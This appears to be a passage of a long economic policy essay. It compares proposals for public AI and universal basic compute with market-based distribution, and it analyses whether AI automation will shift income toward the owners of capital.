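Markets do supply some open models. The Chinese firm DeepSeek and the French firm Mistral have both published model weights. Companies do this to attract developers, sell computing or weaken a rival, and they can stop whenever it no longer suits them.

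This reasoning does not apply to computing power. An hour on a chip serves one user, so there are no valuations to add up, and a market can sell the hour to someone who values it above its cost. The case for public computing has to rest on fairness or monopoly. The Public AI Network makes the monopoly argument. It says that because training is expensive and customers find it hard to switch, large models are prone to become natural monopolies, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. That is plausible, but so far several companies have kept up with one another at the frontier.

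### A public option

In the best-known proposal, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call for the federal government or a state to build its own models and offer them to everyone alongside the private ones. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compares this to the postal service and to a public option in health insurance. Taxpayers would fund the models and an accountable agency would run them. Private companies could still offer their own, but they would have to match or beat the public models on price, quality and ethics.

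Such a service can help people who never use it. If a public bookkeeping service costs $30 a month and works as well as the monopolist's, the monopolist can't charge more than $30. If the public service makes mistakes that cost the shop $25 a month to fix, the monopolist can charge up to $55. The most it can charge is the public price plus the value of its product's better quality, so the shop saves less as the public model gets worse, and nothing if the model is useless.

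The price the agency sets could determine whether private developers stay in the market. It could charge only the $10 for computing and let taxpayers cover the training. That would follow Samuelson's logic, since a trained model can serve one more shop without any more training. But private rivals would have to match $10 and could never recover their own $20 for training, unless they offered something clearly better. At $30, rivals could cover both costs. The Public AI Network's formula, "for free or at-cost", allows either price.

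Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer providing AI as a public good to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake. They share his aims of public control and a public share of the money, but think one fund cannot serve both. If the government owned a large part of Nvidia, they argue on the blog Schneier on Security, a rise in the chipmaker's value from $5 trillion to $10 trillion would double that part of the fund, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They fear the companies would end up influencing the government more than it influenced them. They would instead raise the money with taxes, for example on the energy data centres use or on tokens, and leave control to regulation and a public model. Their example of a public model is Apertus, which Swiss university researchers trained on public supercomputers. They admit it doesn't seriously compete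 with the leading models on performance, but rate it far ahead on transparency and respect for copyright.

Their worry about the fund is reasonable, but they probably overestimate the public model when they say it is far more likely to change how companies behave. Competition pushes companies to improve things customers notice, such as price, reliability and privacy. A shop won't switch suppliers just because a company's most powerful model might help someone build a weapon or is putting bookkeepers in another town out of work. A government with half the votes could at least try to block such a product. It would still need to regulate if it had a public option instead, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders do present their plan as an addition to regulation.

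### How the other plans differ

| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs | What a citizen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public option of Schneier and Nathan Sanders | Federal or state taxpayers | A public agency | Use of a public model, and a limit on what private ones can charge |
| Public AI Network | Governments, partly with money they now spend on private licences | Public institutions, with a direct say for citizens | Essential AI services, free or at cost |
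| Open Future and Bertelsmann paper | Governments and other public funders | Public bodies and communities that manage data and models as common property | Open models and data, and public services that use them |
| Mozilla's plan | Governments, nonprofits and socially minded companies | Each organisation runs its own project | More non-commercial tools to choose from |
| Mazzucato's approach | Not stated | Governments set the direction and many organisations build | No defined entitlement |
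| Altman's shares of computing power | Not stated | Not stated | An equal amount of AI capacity to use, sell, pool or give away |

The Public AI Network has the broadest proposal, which covers public datasets, computing and models, utilities that run whole services, and "moonshots" such as a medical AI for people who rarely see a doctor. It requires public access, public accountability and permanence, so that no private owner can later restrict access to what the public paid for. It cites the flat postal rate that the United States introduced in 1851, which made sending letters across the continent affordable. It suggests giving people a say through citizens' assemblies and data trusts, along with oversight by a public regulator. This is much more demanding than Schneier's agency, and the network does not say who would decide when an assembly and the regulator disagree.

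*White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. The paper, written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and also published by the European think tank Open Future, treats AI as a stack of computing, data and models, and accepts that most public projects will continue to depend on private chips. A related post on the OECD's AI site, *Public AI*, describes six levels of "publicness", from commercial services with some public features to a fully public stack, and advises governments to move up these levels in data and models, where it is easiest. The post says public AI should not aim to compete with commercial systems, whereas Schneier and Nathan Sanders are counting on that competition. But it also calls for a permanently open "capstone" model as close as possible to the frontier. Such a model would compete with commercial ones even if its builders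 didn't intend it to, and would cost far more than the small, specialised models the post also recommends.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published its plan in September 2024. It hopes that many nonprofits, public agencies and companies with social aims will together form a counterweight to commercial AI. Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024) reports that Mozilla asked lawmakers to fund open infrastructure and research, take antitrust action, offer financial incentives for public AI and protect workers. One of Mozilla's examples of public AI was a US government pilot that gave researchers data and computing power, but the pilot relied on help from Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the companies that public AI was meant to counterbalance. In its later strategy, Mozilla also plans to build products itself.

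Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, points out that even a free AI model has to run somewhere, usually in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, a Gulf News op-ed published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she argues that governments should shape the market from the start so that they don't have to tax or regulate "algorithmic rents" afterwards. The op-ed gives a general direction but no budget, institution or entitlement.

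### Altman's shares of computing power

Sam Altman has suggested several times that people might receive AI capacity instead of money. In May 2024 he floated "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, TechSpot reported. By July 2025 he was talking about dividing part of all AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as offering each person one trillion tokens. In April 2026 he said he believed in universal basic income less strongly than before, and spoke of collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him.

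At $1 per million tokens, one trillion tokens would be worth $1 million, and giving that many to each of eight billion people would cost about 67 times the world's annual output. At a tenth of a cent per million, each person's share would be worth $1,000 and the total would be $8 trillion. So the offer only makes sense if AI is almost free, and the tokens would then sell for very little.

The right to resell makes a smaller allotment much like cash. Someone who gets $50 of computing a month and needs only $10 can sell the other $40. Unlike cash, the allotment also protects against scarcity, because its holder can still do the same amount of work with it if prices double. But it is poor insurance against losing a job, because if AI becomes cheap enough to replace most workers, the allotment's resale value falls just when people need the money. Altman himself noted in his February 2025 essay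 *Three Observations* that driving down the cost of AI might have the same effect as an allotment.

He has not said whose chips would supply the shares. A law requiring companies to hand over a fifth of their capacity would be a tax in kind. If a company contributed capacity voluntarily, it could change the terms later. Weeks objects that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes.

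OpenAI has also promoted a "Right to AI". In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's head of policy, describes this as wide access to useful free tools, without any guarantee of direct access to the most advanced systems. He presents the free version of the company's own product as part of that commitment. The free version gives millions of people real access, but OpenAI decides what it includes and how long it lasts. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill that included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. The bill also imposed audits and safety rules, so OpenAI may have opposed it for reasons other than CalCompute.

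### Misuse, large firms and lost wages

Open weights are a public good because nobody can be excluded from using them, whether they are a student in Nairobi or a criminal. This also makes open weights dangerous. If it turns out that a published model can help people make a biological weapon, its developer can delete the original file but not the copies, and users can retrain their copies so that they stop refusing dangerous requests.

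Supporters can answer that public access doesn't require open weights. An agency could serve its model through accounts, refuse harmful requests and withdraw the model if something went wrong. Schneier expects the agency to decide who may use the model for sensitive work such as policing and medicine. People who want a permanently open model near the frontier can't give this answer. An open public model that is weaker than the open models companies have already released adds little danger, because criminals can use the better ones. That defence weakens as the capstone model gets closer to the frontier. A government could reasonably wait to publish weights until equally capable ones are already public, and offer anything stronger only through accounts.

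Free resources may also mostly help large firms. A free model that saves $1 per customer is worth $10 million to a company with ten million customers and very little to a corner shop. Schneier acknowledges that "mega-corporations" could build on public models too. For weights and data this matters less than it seems, because the corporation's use doesn't reduce what is available to the shop. But the shop still has to buy other things, such as hosting. If only three companies can host the free model, they can charge more for hosting and keep most of the gain.

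The OECD post proposes reciprocity, meaning that anyone who benefits from public AI must follow its principles. But standard open-source licences, which the post also calls for, don't allow a publisher to exclude particular users or uses. Conditions are better suited to computing power, because researchers can't use the hours that a large company takes on a public cluster. A government therefore has good reason to ration computing power even if it gives the model weights to everyone.

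The objection about wages is harder to answer. A bookkeeper who loses $100 a month gets access to the same public service as everyone else, including the shop that replaced her. Cheap legal or medical advice would make her smaller income go further, but it wouldn't replace the income she needs for rent. A public option could also speed up the loss. Some shop owners would have kept a bookkeeper they liked when the monopolist charged $99 and replacing her saved only $1, but few would if the public service charged $30 and the saving rose to $70.

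Schneier and Nathan Sanders rely on their taxes on energy or tokens to address this problem, but those taxes would raise the prices that the public option is meant to keep low. If such a tax added $2 to the $10 of computing, the public service would have to charge $32, and it would take the tax revenue from 50 shops to replace what one shop used to pay the bookkeeper.

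## The case for leaving distribution to markets and existing taxes

A public AI service would spend taxpayers' money to lower prices that competition may lower anyway. Opponents of any special scheme for AI argue that rival developers pass most of the gains to customers, that investors pay for the chips and data centres because they hope to profit, and that ordinary taxes and pension funds already collect a share for everyone else. Many add that companies that still lose money have little to give away.

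### What innovators kept from 1948 to 2001

Free-market writers often quote an estimate by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and 2018 Nobel laureate. He calculated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Cafe Hayek's *That’s One Heckuva Rate of Return for ‘the People’!* (2018), a letter to the Wall Street Journal, celebrates the other 98% as the public's gain from private enterprise. AIER, a free-market institute, makes the same argument.

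Nordhaus found that when productivity rose in American business outside farming, prices fell a lot and profits rose only a little, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper. This suggests that innovators kept little of the gain. An innovator kept about 7% of it in the first year, and that profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea and better products appeared.

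Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year for good. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the $100 saving continues. A simple formula gives the innovator's share of the total:

share kept = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*),

where *a* is the share kept in the first year, *d* is the rate at which the profit erodes and *r* is the rate at which people discount future money. With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and *r* at 9%, the answer is 2.2%.

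The estimate covers only profit above the normal return on investment. In the bookkeeping example, it would exclude the $20 that repays the cost of training the model, so shareholders receive much more than 2.2% in total. The estimate is also an average across very different industries. NBER notes that drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the value of their inventions, while nobody can keep the gains from better weather forecasting.

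AI could differ from the average in either direction. The same formula, still with a 9% discount rate, shows how much depends on whether a leading company can stay ahead:

| Share kept in the first year | Profit never erodes | Erodes 20% a year | Erodes 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5% | 4.5% |

If rivals can copy each advance in AI within a year, the public gets nearly all the benefit, even when the first year is very profitable. The developer keeps a larger share if its models speed up its own research enough to keep rivals permanently behind. Data from 1948 to 2001 can't show which will happen, because no invention of that period could do research.

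Investors are betting that AI companies will keep well over 2.2% of the value they create, or that the total will be enormous. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2.55 trillion at their November valuations. If that were 2.2% of the value they will create, the total would be about $116 trillion in today's money, or roughly a year of world output. The shares may also be overpriced, as Nordhaus suspected they were during the internet boom, when the value of computing and internet companies rose by about $6 trillion in five years. That rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the gains from faster innovation, but his estimates justified only about $400 billion.

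### Falling prices and free rivals

AI companies have competed fiercely so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, the cost of the computing that does the shop's accounts would fall from $10 to 77 cents after a year and 6 cents after two.

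How fast AI prices fall depends on the test. Epoch AI earlier found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at 5-fold to 10-fold. Both studies used the prices customers pay, so buyers are getting the savings.

But customers often use the gain to get a better model rather than a smaller bill. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the most advanced models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, presumably because newer models do much more work on each question. Similarly, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is under 4% of the quarter's sales (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A shop can save a great deal if last year's model is good enough, but it may pay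 more than before if it needs the best one.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for abilities that are no longer new. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The review concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models or offering better services around them. The monopolist that charges $99 for bookkeeping would have about a year before its customers could do the same work on a good home computer. Benchmark scores may somewhat overstate the open models' abilities, but even a two-year lag would be short compared with the life of a drug patent.

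This is the strongest part of the market case, and it needs no new agency or tax. Its weakness is that most of the money spent on AI comes from businesses, which don't have to pass their savings on. According to the investment research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September. If an insurer uses cheap AI to handle claims, its policyholders benefit only if insurers also compete with one another; otherwise its shareholders keep the gain.

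A few developers may also end up with the market to themselves. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and few newcomers could raise anything close to that. Free-market critics can rightly answer that antitrust law already deals with monopolies, but American monopoly cases tend to last for years, and a court can't easily create a rival if potential competitors never had the chips.

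### Companies with little profit to share

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the payment would be yearly, not monthly) points out that most businesses traditionally considered AI companies are not yet profitable. The latest accounts of the two largest specialist developers mostly support this. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarised.

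| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, before stock pay | 15%, down from 19% | −109%, up from −150% |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |

OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in, even before counting the $2.6 billion it paid staff in stock. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Without $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of that was an accounting charge linked to Anthropic's financing,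 so the net loss is a poor guide to the business. Most of the charge arose because notes that can convert into Anthropic's shares had become more valuable.

These losses are a good reason not to promise a dividend next year. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies reinvest their profits, so a government that made them pay out cash would slow the growth it wanted to share. That seems right for companies competing to buy chips.

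They are a weaker reason to reject public stakes altogether, because shares have value before a company makes a profit, as Anthropic's share sale showed. Some AI revenue also already becomes profit for other companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its quarterly revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that goes to suppliers such as Google, which is very profitable.

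The losses also complicate the argument about prices, because when a company spends more than two dollars for every dollar its customers pay, investors are subsidizing those customers. Much of OpenAI's spending goes on future models, so revenue from its present service may well cover the cost of running it. But if investors stop funding the losses and weaker developers close, the remaining companies could charge more.

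### The shares people already hold

Once AI companies are profitable, existing federal taxes would, on paper, give the public a much larger share of their profits than the 5% stake OpenAI reportedly offered. The corporate income tax takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. Even if a company paid out the remaining $79 as dividends, a 5% public stake would bring in only about $4. Shareholders who pay the top federal rate on dividends would owe nearly $19 more in tax on that $79.

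In practice the government's claim on profits is smaller. Pension funds and most foreign investors don't pay the tax on dividends, and the big technology companies' effective tax rates are far below 21%. Anyone who favors relying on existing taxes ought to want Congress to narrow that gap.

Pension savers own part of the industry too, and that part is growing. This year Nasdaq cut the wait before a newly listed company can join its index from three months to 15 days, the Miami Herald reported. Funds that follow the index then have to buy the shares, so savers can become part-owners of a company like Anthropic within weeks of its listing, without choosing to. But they buy after most of Anthropic's rise in value, which happened while it was private.

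People also own very different amounts of stock. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has more than $40,000 in technology companies with large AI businesses. A saver with $1,000 in the same fund has about $400 in them, and a bookkeeper with no pension has nothing.

Critics of Sanders's bill are right that it would take half of what savers own in the covered companies, but most people would probably still come out ahead on paper. If the covered companies are worth $14 trillion, as his office assumes, half of that divided equally among 342 million Americans is about $20,500 each. Anyone with less than $41,000 in those companies would gain more than they lost. If the levy cut share prices by 30%, that threshold would fall to about $22,000. The pension argument therefore applies much more to people with large savings than to people with small ones. It is stronger as a rebuttal to the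 false claim that nobody outside Silicon Valley has a stake in AI.

### How an expected levy changes an investor's decision

Investors put up with losses for the prospect of owning a very profitable company. The Financial Times found that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The investors who covered the difference would have supplied less money if they had expected to lose half of the stake they were buying.

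The American Action Forum warns that government stakes would "poison the well of innovation" because politics, rather than the merit of an idea, would decide who gets capital. In Reason, the technology analyst Adam Thierer calls Sanders's bill "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". The objection about investment is more specific and easier to test with numbers.

Suppose an AI start-up needs $50 million. It has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $800 million in five years, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. For simplicity, the investors own all of it. They could earn about 8.4% a year elsewhere, so they want the investment to be worth at least $75 million on average after five years. If the start-up succeeds, its sales will be large enough for the levy to apply.

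| | No levy | 5% levy | 50% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' holding if it succeeds | $800 million | $760 million | $400 million |
| Average, counting the nine failures in ten | $80 million | $76 million | $40 million |
| Do they invest? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the 50% levy, the investors would expect to lose $10 million, because the government shares in the one success and pays for none of the failures. The prospect of the levy can be enough to stop them from investing. If they put the probability that the law will pass at *q*, the investment is worth 80 − 40*q* million dollars on average, which falls below $75 million once *q* is more than one in eight. A bill that has one sponsor and lapses in January probably has very little effect on anyone's plans today, but a similar bill with a real chance of passing would start to reduce the number of start-ups in the country before the vote.

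Investors could put their money abroad instead, since an identical start-up in London or Singapore would still be worth $80 million to them. Those countries might copy the levy if it raised a lot of money, but each would also have a reason to go without it and attract the investment.

Some ventures would go ahead despite a 50% levy. If success were worth $1.6 billion instead of $800 million, the investors would still expect $80 million after the levy, enough to proceed. The projects most at risk are those that barely seemed worth trying, and supporters of the levy could fairly reply that many AI projects are not so marginal. The table also shows that the argument is weak against a 5% stake, which would stop only projects within about 5% of breaking even. Of the public stakes under discussion, only Sanders's is close to large enough for lost investment to be a serious objection.

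How much society loses when a start-up goes unfunded depends partly on the share of value that innovators keep, which Nordhaus estimated. If that share is small, a project that barely repays its investors may be worth many times more to its customers, and the public loses far more than the investors do if it is never built. But if a rival would have built nearly the same thing six months later, most of the public's loss is the delay.

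Reason also argues that a company whose directors may act against its financial interests can hardly stay profitable, which would make the fund fail. That claim is too strong, because electric utilities make money under rules that regularly put customers ahead of shareholders. Still, duties like those in the bill would probably reduce profits, though not eliminate them.

### Cheap AI and the rent

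Lower prices help people in proportion to what they spend on things AI makes cheaper. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,200 of it on rent, $600 on food and $150 on software, tax help and legal advice. If AI makes the last three free, she saves $150 a month, but if she also loses her job to AI, her income falls by $3,000. She would still owe rent, which could even rise if people who own AI shares bid for the same flats.

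AI might eventually make food and housing cheaper by running farms and building sites with fewer people. But land in popular cities would stay scarce, and a worker who loses her job needs somewhere to live in the meantime. Unemployment insurance would help, but in most American states it lasts about six months and replaces only part of a wage.

Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that new technology has destroyed jobs for two centuries and most people have found others. If that continues, the bookkeeper will move to other work, her $150 saving will be a real gain, and a special scheme for AI will be unnecessary. Nordhaus's 98% figure does not settle whether it will continue, because the consumers who received those gains after 1948 mostly lived in households where someone earned a wage, so they could afford the cheaper goods.

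## Will AI concentrate income among the owners of capital?

Every proposal so far depends on a guess about whether wages will continue to support most people. The fear that they won't combines three claims: income will shift from workers to the owners of capital, only a few people own much capital, and those people will keep or extend their lead. Researchers can already test the claim about ownership with official statistics. The other two are forecasts, and a person can believe one without the other.

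### A hundred times more capital

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as chips, robots, buildings and software. As capital accumulates, the effect on workers' share of income depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use 5% more, it is 0.5.

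The standard formula for capital's share of output is

capital's share = *a* × *k*<sup>(*σ* − 1)/*σ*</sup> ÷ (*a* × *k*<sup>(*σ* − 1)/*σ*</sup> + 1 − *a*),

where *a* is the weight on capital, *k* is capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level and *σ* is the elasticity. It assumes competitive markets, in which machines and workers each earn what the last one hired adds to output.

Take weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, and let capital per worker rise a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2 the exponent is ½, the square root of 100 is 10, and capital's share is 3 ÷ 3.7, or 81%. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the share is 0.003 ÷ 0.703, or 0.4%. The same model also gives output and wages:

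| Elasticity | Capital's share (30% at the start) | Output per worker | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 30% | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 81% | 13.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Infinite | 98% | 30.7 times | Unchanged |

Wages rise more at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, even though labour's share of income collapses, because a small share of a very large output can still be a higher wage. A falling labour share therefore suggests growing inequality but not necessarily growing poverty, and arguments about AI often conflate the two.

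The low elasticities have fitted the facts better so far. A haulier with one driver gains little from a tenth truck, so as trucks accumulate they become cheap and drivers become more valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the United States.

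### When trucks drive themselves

Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, expect AI to end that pattern. A self-driving truck needs no driver, so the tenth truck is as useful as the first. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high pay, but a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%.

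In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. AI has advanced so much since then that these dates now look late.

Short of full automation, the tasks machines can't do could keep wages up. Suppose a household spends $50 a month on machine-made goods and $50 on care for an elderly parent. The price of those goods then falls to $5. If the household already has all the goods it wants, it can spend $95 on care, and since there are no more carers than before, their pay rises. Labour's share of the household's spending rises from 50% to 95%. If the household buys ten times as many goods instead, the carer still gets $50.

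Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could rise in this way if important work remained that only people could do. But they think the effect would fade if buyers accepted the machine's version as a reasonable substitute, even if the human job still existed. Nobody can yet measure how many people would accept a machine carer at a tenth of the price.

The bookkeeper's wage starts to fall well before full automation. Once a service does her work for $30, few shops will pay her more than that, and her pay will keep falling as the service gets cheaper. Cheaper goods would make up for part of the loss, but they wouldn't help with her rent.

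In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz model an economy in which machines replace workers. Wages fall at first. If the economy can produce more of every other input, investment can eventually reverse the fall. If an important input is fixed in supply, such as land, its owners collect much of the gain and workers can lose permanently. Total output is still higher, so the winners could compensate the losers and remain better off, but the market doesn't make them do so.

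### Automation one task at a time

The table keeps the weights fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, so it leaves out the most direct way AI could hurt workers. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's weight, while new kinds of work raise it again.

Suppose automation cuts labour's weight in production from 0.7 to 0.35 and at first produces nothing extra. Wages would halve at once, and with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1, capital per worker would have to nearly triple to restore them. Automation harms workers most when the machines are only slightly better than the people they replace. It does less harm when it saves a lot of money, because cheaper production makes people richer and they spend more on the work that remains.

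In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. He reckoned that firms would profitably automate or assist about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their importance, and would save about 14.4% of the cost of each. The gain is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

for the whole decade. He still expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour.

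Acemoglu's inputs came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and they look far too low for systems that finish a day's programming work on their own. But his multiplication is still useful with other numbers. If AI took on 20% of tasks at the same saving, the gain would be about 2.9% over ten years, which is worth having but far smaller than in the world Trammell and Patel describe. To reach that world, AI would have to do most tasks at a small fraction of today's cost, or speed up invention, which Acemoglu's calculation leaves out.

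### Who owns American shares

The richest 1% of American households held $28.3 trillion of company shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Nearly half of that belonged to the richest 0.1%, who still held $13.3 trillion in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures. The 9% of households just below the top 1% held $20.9 trillion. The bottom half held 1.1% of the total, and its share was the same in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

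That is an average of about $21 million per household in the top 1% and roughly $9,000 per household in the bottom half. In the year to September 2025, the top 1%'s holdings grew by $4.4 trillion, about seven times the bottom half's total holdings.

These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately and which more people have. They also don't show that ordinary savers are missing the boom altogether. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, though the share could be that high even if most households owned almost no stocks.

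Trammell and Patel give an even more unequal split for 2023, with the richest tenth owning 93% of public shares. That may be a little high, because in March 2024 the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how its *Distributional Financial Accounts* divided shares among households. The correction hardly affects their argument. They point out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City doesn't produce chips or electricity, so full automation would do little for its owner.

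### Whether the rich would keep pulling away

Unequal ownership today does not necessarily lead to growing inequality. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that it does, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in an automated future.

If one family has $1 million, earns 5% a year on it and saves half of what it earns, while another has $100 million, earns 7% and saves 90%, the richer family goes from being 100 times as wealthy to about 617 times as wealthy after 50 years. Until now, wages have limited this kind of divergence. When the rich saved heavily, their savings paid for more machines, which lowered the return on capital and raised the pay of the people who worked with them. Full automation would remove that correction because the new machines could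 run without workers.

Returns might also become more unequal. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and small savers can rarely buy into them. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and longer lives to preserve fortunes that heirs would once have squandered. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. They propose a progressive tax on capital, agreed between countries.

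Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income could rise from 30% to 70% and stop there rather than reach 100%. Labour's share becomes negligible only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if investors still earn enough on each additional machine to justify buying it, however many there already are.

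The earlier example supports this objection. Suppose the capital stock starts at three times yearly output, so that a 30% share gives capital a return of 10% a year before wear and tear. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls to 8% by the time capital per worker has doubled. If investors want 3% a year for waiting and machines lose 5% of their value each year, investors stop adding machines when the return reaches 8%, and capital's share settles at about 38%. Saving alone would never produce the hundredfold rise in capital per worker that takes capital's share to 81%, because machines would also have to become much cheaper or better.

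Albrecht adds that fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If the hardware loses 30% of its value a year, investors need a return of 33%, which is much harder to sustain. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the progress that makes old chips lose value also makes new ones better for the same money. Each dollar invested therefore buys more computing power every year. When progress slows, obsolescence slows too, and the required return falls again.

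Albrecht's benchmark also assumes that, in the long run, savers supply any amount of capital at the same return. If that is true, automation can't permanently enrich the owners of capital, because new saving competes away any extra return and the gains go to wages. Albrecht uses the same assumption to argue that workers would bear a capital tax, since people would build fewer machines.

Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo dropped this assumption in *Uneven Growth* (2022). In their model, families build up fortunes over time but occasionally lose them. Because of these losses, saving does not rise enough to bring the return back to its earlier level after automation raises it. The higher return makes large fortunes grow faster, while wages at the bottom can stagnate even though the economy is more productive. They found that automation could account for part of the rise in American inequality.

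Moll, Rachel and Restrepo reach a less extreme result than Trammell and Patel. They find that inequality rises to a new level and stays there, because families keep losing their fortunes. The two accounts differ mainly on whether families will still lose fortunes once AI manages the money and trusts restrict what heirs can spend. History favours Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, but it offers no evidence on fortunes managed by AI.

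In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but disputes their unstated assumptions. Their essay assumes that people, rather than AI systems, will keep owning the capital, that people will stay in control, and that someone will enforce property claims of unlimited size. He argues that if AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly everything. He also doubts that inequality would matter much in a world so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable, though he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power.

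These are good objections to a forecast about the 22nd century, but they matter much less if labour's share of income falls by ten percentage points over the next decade. People would certainly still own shares in companies then, and courts would still enforce their claims.

### Ordinary returns and the rents of a few firms

The formula for capital's share assumes that firms compete, so it leaves out economic rent, which was $69 of the monopolist's $99 in the bookkeeping example. But even at the competitive price of $30, the $100 the shop used to pay in wages becomes $30 of income for owners of capital and a $70 saving for the shop.

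Falling AI prices and antitrust cases can shrink the $69 but not the $30. A public stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would also mostly capture rents, if those companies earn any, and would miss the profits of firms that only use AI. If the income goes to ordinary returns, people without capital need a share of companies in general, through a broad fund or taxes on all capital income. If a few firms collect rents, a tax on those firms or a stake in them can raise money with less harm to investment.

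In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz similarly distinguished the surplus that innovators collect from changes in the value of everyone else's work and property. Past technologies affected incomes mostly through these changes in value. Trammell and Patel note that railway owners and engineers received little of the growth that railways made possible, compared with the people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail. AI fits this pattern so far, since its two largest specialist developers are still losing money.

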